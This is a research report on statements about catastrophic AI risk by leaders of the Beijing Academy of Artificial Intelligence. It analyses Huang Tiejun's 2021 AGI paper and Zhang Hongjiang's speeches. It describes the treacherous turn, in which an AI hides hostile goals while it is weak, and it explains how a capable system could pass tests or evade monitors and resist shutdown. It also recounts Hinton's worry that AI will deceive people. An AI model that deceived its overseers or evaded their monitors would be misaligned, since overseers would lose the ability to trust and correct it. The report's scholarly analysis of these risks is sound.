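# Public statements on catastrophic AI risk by leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

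## The academy, its leaders and the terms they use

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院) is a non-profit research institute in Beijing's Haidian district. City and district authorities launched it in November 2018, and the city government funds it. BAAI does basic AI research, builds large models (the usual Chinese term for big neural networks trained on broad data) and hosts a yearly conference that draws well-known foreign researchers. Several people who have led BAAI have warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction.

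Readers outside China know warnings of catastrophic AI risk mainly from the heads of American AI companies. BAAI's leaders, by contrast, work at an institute that owes its existence to a municipal government, and they mostly speak in Chinese. Readers need to know what kind of body BAAI is and which post each speaker held at the time to judge these statements. Some of the terms also change meaning when translated into English.

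### Between the city, the universities and the companies

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing. The minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, attended, as Deng reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On the same day, the city issued an action plan for AI under the guidance of the science ministry and the municipal government, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). BAAI's direct founders were the city's Science & Technology Commission and Haidian District, according to an account on the Beijing Municipal Government's English website. The same account says the institute aimed to become one of the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years and to help Beijing lead the world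 in AI innovation by 2028.

The Beijing government also funded BAAI, putting in 340 million yuan (about $53 million) in 2018 and 2019, VentureBeat reported. A Beijing official promised in 2019 that the support would continue. Figures for later years are poor. LabIndex's *BAAI*, an entry in an online directory of AI laboratories, gives an estimate of 3 to 5 billion yuan a year. That is about 18 to 29 times the yearly average for 2018 and 2019, and the entry cites no source, so the estimate is best left aside.

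Legally, though, BAAI is a "private non-enterprise unit" (民办非企业单位), according to LabIndex. This Chinese category covers non-profit organisations that are neither companies nor organs of the state. When the United States put the institute on a trade blacklist in 2025, BAAI's staff protested that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution", a phrase that appears in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. "Private" accurately describes the registration but gives little information about who started or paid for the institute, and "state-backed" is the fairer short label.

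City officials also class BAAI as a "new-type R&D institution" (新型研发机构). Beijing has ten of these, in fields such as quantum technology and brain science, and they give researchers long-term, stable support, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). In 2019 BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, told a conference that the institute worked under trial rules the city had issued for such institutions the year before. The news site Huanqiu reported him as saying that BAAI gave targeted support to key researchers without changing the rights and interests of the universities, companies and institutes already in the field.

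A scientist could take BAAI's support and keep a job elsewhere. When the BAAI scholars scheme launched, Huanqiu reported that the institute brought together Peking University, Tsinghua University and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan, and that it planned to choose 100 "BAAI scholars" in 2019 alone. The scholars were divided into four grades, from chief scientists to young researchers. BAAI also planned joint laboratories with universities and companies for work on large practical needs. Three years after its founding, its research team had more than 260 members, including 94 part-time scholars, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. On its recruitment page at Tsinghua, BAAI lists companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members and calls itself a "collaborative hub".

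Huang described the division of labour more bluntly in a May 2025 interview with the *Beijing News*. He said BAAI's task was "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", and that the start-ups that had grown out of it were a by-product. He also spoke of a duty to help move the world's centre of science and technology to China, with Beijing in the lead. *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, summarises the interview.

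BAAI's ties to government continued after its founding. A vice-minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing both spoke at the opening of its June 2023 conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). The conference had a particular focus on AI risk, and its foreign speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

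In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only under licence. The stated reason, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), was that BAAI and a Beijing firm had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice gives no evidence for this. Officials now review licence applications for BAAI with a presumption of denial. BAAI called the decision unjustified and replied that its research was open to anyone and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety, as Cheng reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025).

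### Three leaders and their dates in post

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, came to the academy from industry. After a doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark, he worked at the National University of Singapore and, from 1995, at HP Labs in Silicon Valley. He returned to China in 1999, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. At Microsoft he was assistant managing director of its Asian research laboratory and later chief technology officer of its Asia-Pacific research and development group. He then ran the software company Kingsoft and founded its cloud business. By late 2023 he was also a venture partner at Source Code Capital, an investment firm, and a senior adviser to the Carlyle Group. These details come from SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker's biography for the Singapore Conference on AI.

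Huang Tiejun, a professor of computer science at Peking University, headed a department there when he became BAAI's first director in November 2018. English texts translate his Chinese title, *yuanzhang* (院长), as dean, president or director, and this report uses "director". His interest in machines that surpass people predates the institute. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on Huang and two other scientists, traces it to a 2015 article about a "superbrain".

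Wang Zhongyuan succeeded Huang as director in February 2024. He earned all his degrees at Renmin University of China and began his career at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He then worked at Facebook, led search and language work at the delivery company Meituan, and became a technical vice-president at Kuaishou, a short-video company, in 2020. The month of his appointment comes from LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, which is not a strong source, but it is consistent with his signing of a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* also includes a photograph of him speaking as BAAI's head that June.

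Zhang probably gave up the chair between June and October 2023, though the exact date is unclear. On 15 June, Will Knight (2023) called him "BAAI chair" in his newsletter for *WIRED*. Four months later, Zhang attended a meeting of AI scientists at Ditchley Park in England, held on 18–20 October. In the list of signatories published by Tsinghua AIR (the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University), he appears as an adviser (顾问) to BAAI. The other three Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, are listed as heads of their institutes or research centres, so Zhang would probably have been listed as chairman if he had still held the post.

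SCAI's biography, dated 4 December 2023, is evidence to the contrary, since it has "Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence" under his name. But the text below that heading lists him as chairman of BAAI's Academic Advisory Committee, and the heading looks like a shortened form of that title. He still chaired the committee in March 2024, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). The English version of that article translates BAAI as the "Institute of Wisdom", an over-literal reading of the academy's short Chinese name, Zhiyuan (智源).

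So Zhang most probably left the chairmanship between mid-June and mid-October 2023. It is less clear when Huang became chairman. He signed the Beijing statement of March 2024 as chairman, and Logogram still calls him that in an essay written no earlier than mid-2025. If he succeeded Zhang immediately, he was both chairman and director for some months.

| Period | Chair | Director |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to June 2023 | Zhang Hongjiang | Huang Tiejun |
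| June to October 2023 | Zhang, then probably Huang | Huang Tiejun |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | Probably Huang Tiejun | Huang Tiejun |
| From February 2024 | Huang Tiejun | Wang Zhongyuan |

These dates matter because a statement counts as a BAAI leader's only if the speaker held a BAAI post when he made it. Any post he had already left is marked "former". Huang's 2015 article is therefore background, since BAAI did not yet exist. Zhang was chairman when he made his remarks in early June 2023. What he signed that October also counts, because he was still an adviser, though by then a former chairman. For remarks he made well after March 2024, "founding chairman" is the safe description because it refers to the past. Scientists who held a BAAI post alongside a main job elsewhere are less clearly BAAI leaders and need separate treatment.

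### What the words mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do the range of mental tasks humans can. Speakers disagree about whether it must also be aware of itself. In a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, Huang and six co-authors wrote that a general system handles many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas "narrow" AI needs a separate system for each. They added that the concept stresses the existence of consciousness. Three years later, Huang forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do anything humans can, and in the passage that Logogram quotes he described them by their perception, abilities and speed. It helps to check which meaning a speaker intends when "AGI" appears in a translated speech, because a warning about conscious machines rests on different assumptions from a warning about very capable ones.

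*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The 2021 paper uses a slightly less demanding definition, requiring abilities far beyond those of humans "in various fields". The line between superintelligence and AGI can be unclear. Huang predicted machines in the 2040s that would match human abilities and be orders of magnitude faster, which would already be superintelligence by many definitions.

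*Catastrophic risk* covers very large, society-wide harm from AI, whether or not humanity survives it. *Existential risk* is the subset that involves human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as lasting subjection to machines. Most conceivable catastrophes are not existential. For example, a terrorist attack with a weapon that AI helped to design could kill millions without destroying civilisation. The signatories at Ditchley Park mentioned the danger of such an attack and existential risk in separate sentences. The Chinese version of their statement uses 生存性风险 for "existential risk". It literally means "risk to survival" and suggests extinction more readily than the broader English term does.

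*Loss of control* (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term covers failures of any severity, including those in limited systems that do modest damage. A person could also do enormous harm with an AI that obeys every instruction, without any loss of control. Chinese scientists also use the expression for more ordinary failures. Logogram quotes Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua, who said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to the difficulty of controlling the neural networks of that time.

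### *Anquan*: safety, security or both

The most troublesome word is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety", protection against unintended harm, and "security", protection against deliberate harm. English speakers who work on AI usually keep the two apart. The translator of the 2021 paper used "security" everywhere, explaining in a note that choosing between the two words case by case would have taken a good deal of subjective judgement.

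The choice is consistent, but it makes the English text read oddly. Under the heading of "security risks", Huang and his co-authors discuss hackers who steal personal data, a European rocket that failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could hold, and a machine that redesigns itself until people no longer understand it. An English-speaking specialist would call only the hackers a security problem. The rocket is a safety failure, and the self-improving machine is what "AI safety" researchers chiefly worry about. Someone who saw only the translated title might expect an article on cyber-attacks.

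The Ditchley Park statement called for independent auditors to check developers' "information security and model safety". The Chinese text that Tsinghua AIR published also uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety" (信息安全和模型安全). The meetings are called the International Dialogues on AI Safety in English, but Tsinghua AIR's English report on the March 2024 session has "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue".

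Translators can also make the opposite error. An official or executive who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of data leaks or hostile foreign software, and translating the term as "AI safety" makes the speaker sound worried about runaway machines. Readers need the surrounding sentences to tell what a speaker fears.

Translation can also change how sure a speaker sounds. In the English text from Ditchley Park, the signatories say they believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses 将, "will", instead of "may". Tsinghua AIR printed the two texts one after the other and labelled the English one as the original, so "may" should be taken as the wording Zhang and his fellow signatories endorsed.

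## Huang Tiejun's written case that AGI could end in catastrophe

Huang Tiejun made his main written argument that AGI could end in catastrophe in a seven-page paper in a Chinese engineering journal. He published it with six co-authors in 2021, while he was BAAI's director. Six years earlier, before BAAI existed, he had written alone about the same kind of machine, and far more hopefully.

### The "superbrain" of 2015

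On 7 January 2015 the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* carried an essay in which Huang asked whether humans could build a "super brain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier, according to Logogram. Engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or simulate it on a computer. Huang did not think anyone had to explain intelligence first. In 2017 he defended copying the brain as ordinary engineering practice, like the work that produced the first aeroplane, and in 2026 he was still saying that understanding models is not a precondition.

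A copy of the brain would only make machines as capable as people. Huang expected them to go further because electronic devices outperform biological tissue and data for machine learning keeps accumulating. Machines can also run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. Given the exponential trends in technology, he thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He expected AGI around 2045.

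In this essay, Huang treated self-improvement as a reason for optimism. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity would escape its physical limits and merge into the machine's "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic: "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." He closed with Alan Turing's line, put into classical Chinese, that people can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there to do. Logogram's summary includes Huang's doubt but mentions no safeguards against a bad outcome.

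Such ideas had a mixed reputation in Chinese computer science. In February 2015, a translated American blog post about superintelligence spread widely on the messaging app WeChat. That June, Wang (2015) asked in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), a column for the China Computer Federation, whether the theory behind the post was science or junk. Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, complained of scientific fantasies and hand-drawn charts with no real data. Huang had published before the post reached Chinese readers, so he was not responding to its popularity.

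### A paper for planners

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the subject much more darkly. Huang is the sixth of its seven authors, and the last is Gao Wen, a senior computer scientist at Peking University. The paper was part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on AI security and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development. In official Chinese usage, that phrase usually refers to technology China can make and run without foreign suppliers, and has little to do with keeping AI under human control. The authors were advising planners, which helps explain why recommendations fill more than half of the short paper.

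The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", for AGI. Since the 1980s, philosophers have used "strong AI" to mean a machine that really has a mind, rather than one that only behaves as if it does. Consciousness is therefore a natural part of the subject, and the paper treats it that way throughout.

The 2021 paper also reports a disagreement among Chinese scientists about whether to pursue AGI at all. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a goal, and he advised against active research on it. Huang replied in the next issue. The paper summarises his view that humanity cannot remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence.

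Liu and colleagues complain that China lags behind the international frontier in research on AGI security, and that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to the value of, and need for, AGI security. This was unusually direct criticism, and one of the signatories ran an institute that builds large models. But they also present the problem as a gap that China should close, which is a good way to ask a planning body for money and staff. They point to American and European initiatives on the subject, and their last recommendation is to train more Chinese specialists.

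### Where the danger comes from

The paper traces the risks of AGI to models that nobody can explain, to algorithms and hardware that fail, and to consciousness that nobody can control.

The paper gives a medical example of an unexplained model. If a system diagnoses a patient from their data and doctors cannot tell which factors it considered, they can judge its reliability only from statistics, and they cannot rule out that something irrelevant swayed the result. Liu and colleagues expect the same problem with a "neurocomputer", Huang's favoured route to AGI, which imitates nerve cells and carries its signals as spikes. They say nobody knows whether noise among the spikes affects the machine's answers.

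They add the Wall Street "flash crash" to the failed rocket and the data thieves as an example of unreliability. They blame the crash on a false assumption in an automated system and put the loss at over a trillion dollars, though prices mostly recovered the same day. None of these cases involves AGI. They support the modest claim that complicated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a widely used system does more damage when it fails.

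The argument depends mostly on the third danger. Designers of a self-developing system choose an initial agent and the rules by which it will evolve. The authors say designers can control the initial agent well, but AGI could write its own rules of evolution, perhaps more efficiently than people can. This is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each improved version of the system is also better at making improvements, until the system is far beyond human understanding. An *intelligence explosion* is a very fast run of such improvements.

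Huang and his co-authors also write that a conscious AGI would exchange information with others of its kind, understand the world better and gradually take over human activities. Lawyers would have to decide whether it was property or a legal subject. Huang and his co-authors do not explain how self-improvement would make a machine conscious.

### The treacherous turn and the limits of testing

Liu and colleagues then propose to assess AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they use the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape of tasks, which they take from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Height stands for difficulty, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of intelligence. After that, machines replace people in AI research, and progress leaps forward.

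Under motivation, the paper covers worries about both human motives, such as an arms race in AI weapons, and the machine's own. It argues that people need not fear AI while it is weak and they can control it, but that once it is conscious and surpasses them in every ability, they will find it hard to judge whether it will go on obeying. The paper calls this situation the "treacherous turn".

The phrase "treacherous turn" comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goals conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, it hides the conflict and cooperates, because open defiance would get it switched off or rewritten. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, its behaviour changes suddenly and it acts on the goals it had all along. The 2021 definition leaves out the concealment that makes the turn treacherous.

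The authors return to concealment under the heading of behaviour, where they treat people as principals and AGI as their agent, much as shareholders rely on a manager. Bostrom also uses this comparison. They say an AGI can adopt different strategies as its knowledge and analytical powers allow, so observing it in early tests cannot support rational conclusions about its later reliability.

A little probability shows why. Suppose a tester wonders whether a system is loyal or only pretending. After the system passes a test, Bayes' rule gives

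odds of pretence after the test = odds before × P(pass if pretending) ÷ P(pass if loyal).

If a pretender passes as reliably as a loyal system, the fraction equals 1 and the tester learns nothing from the result, no matter how many such tests they run.

The reasoning is sound but covers less than the paper claims. It applies to a system that already has hostile aims, can tell when people are testing it, and can hide those aims without slipping up. Many early systems will lack at least one of these traits, so passing a test does give some information about them. A failed test is always useful. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. The paper's claim weakens from one sentence to the next, from early monitoring that "cannot" support the inference to behaviourist methods that "may" fail as a result.

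The scheme is weak as an assessment. It contains no measurements and no threshold at which anyone should stop, so two laboratories could apply it to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

### From an intelligence explosion to catastrophe

The paper's conclusion states that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The Chinese and English abstracts make only the weaker claim that human beings may face significant security risks in the age of AGI.

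Liu and colleagues never set out the argument for this conclusion in one place. A reader who collects the pieces gets something like this:

1. AI will one day be able to design AI better than people can.
2. It will then improve itself repeatedly, and its abilities will far exceed human ones.
3. People will not be able to explain such a system, and its early good behaviour will not show them how it will behave later.
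4. The system may become conscious, make its own decisions and stop obeying.
5. A system that powerful, and no longer obedient, would do catastrophic harm.
6. So unless people prepare in advance, an intelligence explosion will end in catastrophe.

Machines that design better machines do not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Let *I* be a system's skill at designing AI, and suppose that skill grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*, with *k* and *p* constant and positive. If *p* is greater than 1, each gain speeds up the next so much that *I* becomes infinite in a finite time. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Research also needs chips and experiments, which take time however clever the designer is. The paper does not discuss whether returns would rise or fall. It describes AGI's powers of computation and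 analysis as "theoretically limitless", which cannot be literally true of a physical machine, though the limits may lie very far above human ability.

The step from consciousness to disobedience is weaker. Conscious beings often obey orders, and a machine without consciousness can still do something its makers would hate. In the paper's own example, an AI with the goal of making people smile could make them happy, or it could stimulate their facial muscles. It could choose the muscles without having any feelings if its goal were badly written and it had the means to pursue it.

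Bostrom's version of the argument connects great ability to great danger without relying on consciousness. He argues that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a capable planner reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The 2021 paper borrows much of the surrounding material from his book but omits these two claims, so it has to rely on consciousness to make the connection. Logogram suggests that in some passages "consciousness" means what English-speaking researchers now call situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) or scheming (secretly working against its overseers). The argument is much stronger with either meaning.

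Even then it would not justify "inevitably". Elsewhere in the paper, the effect of AGI's decisions on human survival "remains unknown", and superintelligence "may" betray people. Premises like these support the conclusion that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic, but do not show that it must be if nobody takes precautions.

The word "default" is as important as "inevitably", because Huang and his co-authors were describing what would happen if nobody intervened. They immediately went on to ask humanity to find countermeasures, and they gave neither a date nor a probability for the outcome.

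The conclusion of the 2021 paper follows Bostrom closely. Bostrom opens his chapter on control by supposing that catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion. He then asks whether people could arrange a controlled detonation, choosing the initial conditions to get the outcome they want, or at least one within an acceptable range. The paper's conclusion has the same elements in nearly the same order, but it has no citation at that point and states his supposition as fact.

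### Remedies, and an explosion under control

Huang and his co-authors divide their remedies between the research stage and the application stage. For research, they want better theory, interpretable models and strict limits on an AGI's values. Because nobody can read values from source code, they propose controlling the system's behaviour. Engineers would write explicit rules for each action the system may take, and a separate monitor, which they compare to an immune system, would watch it and interrupt it when it departed from acceptable values. They also call for common standards for model design, training, data and security.

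This is hard to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues say about testing. If a capable AGI can adapt its behavior to its situation, it can also adapt to the monitor. Unlike a test, a monitor only has to catch a bad action as it happens, not predict it. This advantage helps as long as the system is too weak to deceive or disable the monitor. But Liu and colleagues give no reason to expect the monitor to work against a superintelligence, which is the subject of the conclusion.

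For the application stage, the paper therefore turns to motives and lists four approaches, all from Bostrom. Designers can specify rules or goals directly, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but then they must define "harm" and "human" and get it right the first time, which the paper describes as impossible at present. They can give the system modest ambitions, so that it limits itself. They can start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, though its motives may change in the process. Or they can specify a procedure for the AI to work out the right standards itself. The paper adopts none of these approaches and moves on to giving AGI human values, and then to international cooperation.

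The paper's recommendations conflict most sharply in its conclusion. To protect privacy, the paper says, people should control AGI so that it serves them passively and does not learn on its own initiative. A few lines later, the paper calls for humanity to "design a controlled intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, a machine improves itself on its own initiative, which a machine that only serves passively cannot do. Earlier, the paper also recommends building AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn.

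The ban on independent learning may cover only personal data, since the authors justify it on privacy grounds. The call for a controlled explosion makes more sense in light of Huang's 2018 reply. Someone who believes that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence will see little point in forbidding an explosion and will want to shape the conditions under which it starts. The authors quote that belief in their introduction but do not use it in their conclusion, although their argument there needs it.

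### A muddled paper, and an early one

Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and perhaps conceptually confused. The authors expect meta-learning to make models easier to interpret and to help develop human-like consciousness, but Logogram objects that a single, more abstract learning mechanism might well be harder to interpret than many simple ones. Logogram also points out that the authors treat consciousness as something to develop in this passage and something to fear elsewhere. This inconsistency is the more serious fault, because the argument for catastrophe relies on consciousness being dangerous.

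Logogram's other complaint is that the discussion of values reads like a ramble of related thoughts. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible" way to give AGI human values. These algorithms would generate rules at random, score them and keep the best. The paper then adds a sentence on reinforcement learning. In the next paragraph, it says that reproducing the process by which people acquire values would be extremely difficult and possible only by emulating a whole brain.

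The confusion probably arises in part because the 2021 paper condenses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* too much. Bostrom treats evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning and the human way of acquiring values as separate options, and his remark about brain emulation concerns only the human way. The paper runs the options together, so the remark seems to cancel the recommendation before it. A hurried summary of Bostrom's list is a lesser fault than self-contradiction, but it means the paper adds little of its own on the hardest part of the problem.

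Logogram also counts the paper among the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, and says it roughly matches an English-language division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to check what a system is doing, which people cannot do with unexplained models. Robustness means working properly under unexpected conditions. Specification means making a system pursue what its designers intended, and corresponds only loosely to "uncontrollable consciousness". The paper's remedies also resemble later research on interpreting models and on using systems that people do not trust.

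A similar Chinese warning had appeared in 2020, when Fang Binxing, a network-security scientist at Guangzhou University, wrote that AI systems might evolve to the point of harming people to defend their own "right to survive". The 2021 paper was broader. It described a catastrophic outcome, listed causes and proposed countermeasures, and it appeared in a Chinese policy journal more than a year before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

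### How much of it is Huang's

A joint paper is weaker evidence of one person's belief than an essay he wrote alone. In computer science, the first author usually does most of the writing, and the senior people who direct the work are often listed last. Huang is listed sixth of seven, which fits a supervisor better than a drafter. His authorship shows that he was willing to put his name to the argument, but not that he chose the word "inevitably" or would have used it on his own.

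Huang is the sole or first author of four of the 23 works that Liu and colleagues cite. These are two publications on neurocomputers, the 2018 reply and the "superbrain" essay, which the paper cites on whole-brain emulation. His ideas therefore shaped the parts about how to build AGI and why the effort cannot stop, but the case for catastrophe comes mostly from Bostrom.

The alarm was probably more than a formality, since Huang had already written about self-improving machines and wondered about devils in his own 2015 essay. Together, the two texts suggest that by 2021 he took the risk of catastrophe seriously while still wanting people to build AGI. They do not show how likely he thought catastrophe was. His speeches and interviews from 2023 onwards are better evidence of that because he speaks for himself in them.

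### A sentence without its authors

The line about catastrophe later reached English-speaking policy readers on its own. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements on extreme risk from both countries and listed this one first among the Chinese examples. They credit it to scientists from Peking University's computer science department and note the university's high standing, but the entry omits Huang's and Gao's names and the year. They mention BAAI in a footnote about a different statement, without mentioning there that the institute's director had signed the statement about catastrophe.

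Wasil and Durgin kept the "if" at the start of the sentence, so they did not turn it into a prediction. They put "intelligence explosion" in bold. They left out the lines that follow in the original, about the search for countermeasures and the hope of a controlled explosion, so someone who read only the extract would think the scientists were simply pessimistic.

The two compilers started from a Chinese term for AGI, found further keywords such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and gave priority to officials and the senior academics who advise them. They looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. They call their approach neither systematic nor comprehensive. Such a search can prove that these statements exist but not show how common they are, because it would never turn up a sceptic such as Zhou Zhihua.

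Wasil and Durgin conclude from their examples that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some of the dangers, and they mention that top Chinese scientists discuss "intelligence explosions". The 2021 sentence is their only Chinese example that uses the term. Its idea came from a book written in Oxford, so the agreement partly reflects the fact that scientists in Beijing had read the same book as their counterparts abroad.

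## Zhang Hongjiang's speeches and interviews

Zhang Hongjiang gave his best-documented warning of human extinction on 24 March 2024, in a speech at the China Development Forum in Beijing. A research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, hosts the forum each year, and one of the centre's deputy directors chaired Zhang's session. Zhang had probably stepped down as BAAI's chairman the year before, and the organisers introduced him as its founder and founding chairman.

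Unlike Huang Tiejun, who is a named author of a paper with references, Zhang Hongjiang made his points on stage or to reporters, and other people decided which points to write down.

### The forum speech and its two records

The Chinese and English versions of the speech are both third-person summaries, not transcripts. In the English version, Zhang warns that the risks of AGI "could even lead to human extinction". The forum's organiser, the China Development Research Foundation (2024), published the Chinese version, which reads 甚至可能导致人类灭绝. This means the same and is just as tentative, so translation did not change how sure he sounds, whereas it did for the Ditchley Park statement.

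The warning appears twice in the Chinese text. The writer first states it without adding "Zhang said". The second passage, near the end, begins with those words and has Zhang describing catastrophic consequences worldwide and a danger that could amount to human extinction. This passage is better evidence that the idea was his. Two people from China Development Press wrote and reviewed the summary, and a third at the foundation checked it. They left in a reference to "ChatGPT 3.0", a product that never existed, so individual phrases may not be Zhang's. But it is hard to believe that they added human extinction to a speech at a state forum on their own initiative and that none of them removed it.

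Most of the speech was about the promise of AI. Zhang described a robot that, when told to pick the extinct animal from a pile of toys, picks up the dinosaur. He called large models a new operating system, with graphics chips replacing CPUs as the main processors in computing. He also said that internet platforms without a large model would not remain platforms. He described AI as a fourth technological revolution, after the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions, and said it would create a series of new industries.

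He explained this progress by the *scaling law*, the observation that models improve steadily with more data and computing power. He also adapted Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in chips, to AI models. In his version, models advance by a generation every one or two years, the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. At those rates, training would become about 60% cheaper in a year, and the cost of running a model would fall to a thousandth. The second figure is startling, and the Chinese text has no source for either rate.

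Zhang's enthusiasm and his warning both assume that AI will keep improving very fast, so his praise for the technology did not contradict what he said about its dangers. It does show that he was not asking anyone to stop developing it. He asked for red lines, better governance and research into keeping AI from crossing those lines, and he gave the highest priority to cooperation between the world's scientists and policymakers.

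### From faster learning to loss of control

In the Chinese summary, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Digital systems can learn from one another and hand on what they have accumulated to the next system.
2. AGI will therefore soon surpass human intelligence in every respect.
3. Human learning ability follows an almost flat straight line and machine learning an exponential curve, so once the two cross, people cannot catch up.
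4. Machines will then take the new jobs as well as the old ones.
5. Worse than unemployment, a system that can improve itself would bring deep risks for humanity.

Zhang credits the first step to Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, but two copies of a neural network have the same internal numbers, so engineers can transfer what one copy has learned straight to the other. The Chinese summary calls this the greater "efficiency" of digital computing, which is easy to misread as energy efficiency. Brains use far less power than digital machines. *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (Synced, 2023) reports that Hinton, in his talk at BAAI's June 2023 conference, explored analog hardware because it could run large models on much less energy.

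If human ability grows by a fixed amount each year and machine ability doubles, the two lines eventually cross, however far ahead people start. If people start at 100 and gain 10 a year, and machines start at 1, machines overtake people in the eighth year. If people start at 1,000 instead, it happens only three years later, in the eleventh. But this requires the doubling to continue, and growth that will later level off can look exponential for a long time. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the learning ability of people and machines on one scale.

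Even if Zhang is right about the curves, learning faster than people would not be enough for a machine to escape their control. It would also need an aim that conflicts with theirs, the means to act on it, and a way to keep people from noticing or stopping it. Zhang remarked in 2024 that chess machines no longer need human help, yet they threaten nobody, because they have no aims beyond the board and no means of pursuing any. Self-improvement makes a system more capable but doesn't explain what aims it would have.

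Two speakers at Zhang's own conference had discussed what goals superintelligent systems might have. Hinton was most worried that such systems would become very good at deceiving people, since a machine that can deceive people can get them to act for it. He knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. He also saw a small advantage for humanity in the fact that people build these systems, which may therefore lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that designers could set a system's goals so that it would have no drive to dominate anyone. Zhang's speech, as summarised, takes up Hinton's point about learning but omits this dispute about goals, which matters more to whether extinction is likely.

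### Altman and *WIRED* in June 2023

Zhang had sounded much milder nine months earlier. On 10 June 2023, Sam Altman opened the conference's forum on AI safety and alignment by video link, and Zhang, still BAAI's chairman, questioned him after his talk. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a programme notice, shows that the forum ran all day that Saturday.

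The exchange is poor evidence of Zhang's opinions because reporters wrote about Altman, the guest. Synced gives some of Altman's remarks from the question session but none of the questions, and in places has "API safety" where he must have meant AGI safety. Altman called AGI safety one of the most important areas for finding common ground. He proposed international standards, as well as cooperation to verifiably build trust that developers were working safely. He also told the conference that OpenAI would release more of its models as open source as part of its safety efforts, without naming a model or a date, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023).

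In an interview with *WIRED* that month, Zhang said AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about new capabilities (Knight, 2023, *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI*). He thought Altman was "doing humankind a service" by touring the world to talk to governments. He said several Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed the open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems, but that BAAI had long focused on more immediate risks. He added that there would "definitely" be more work on alignment, though he called the issue tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer".

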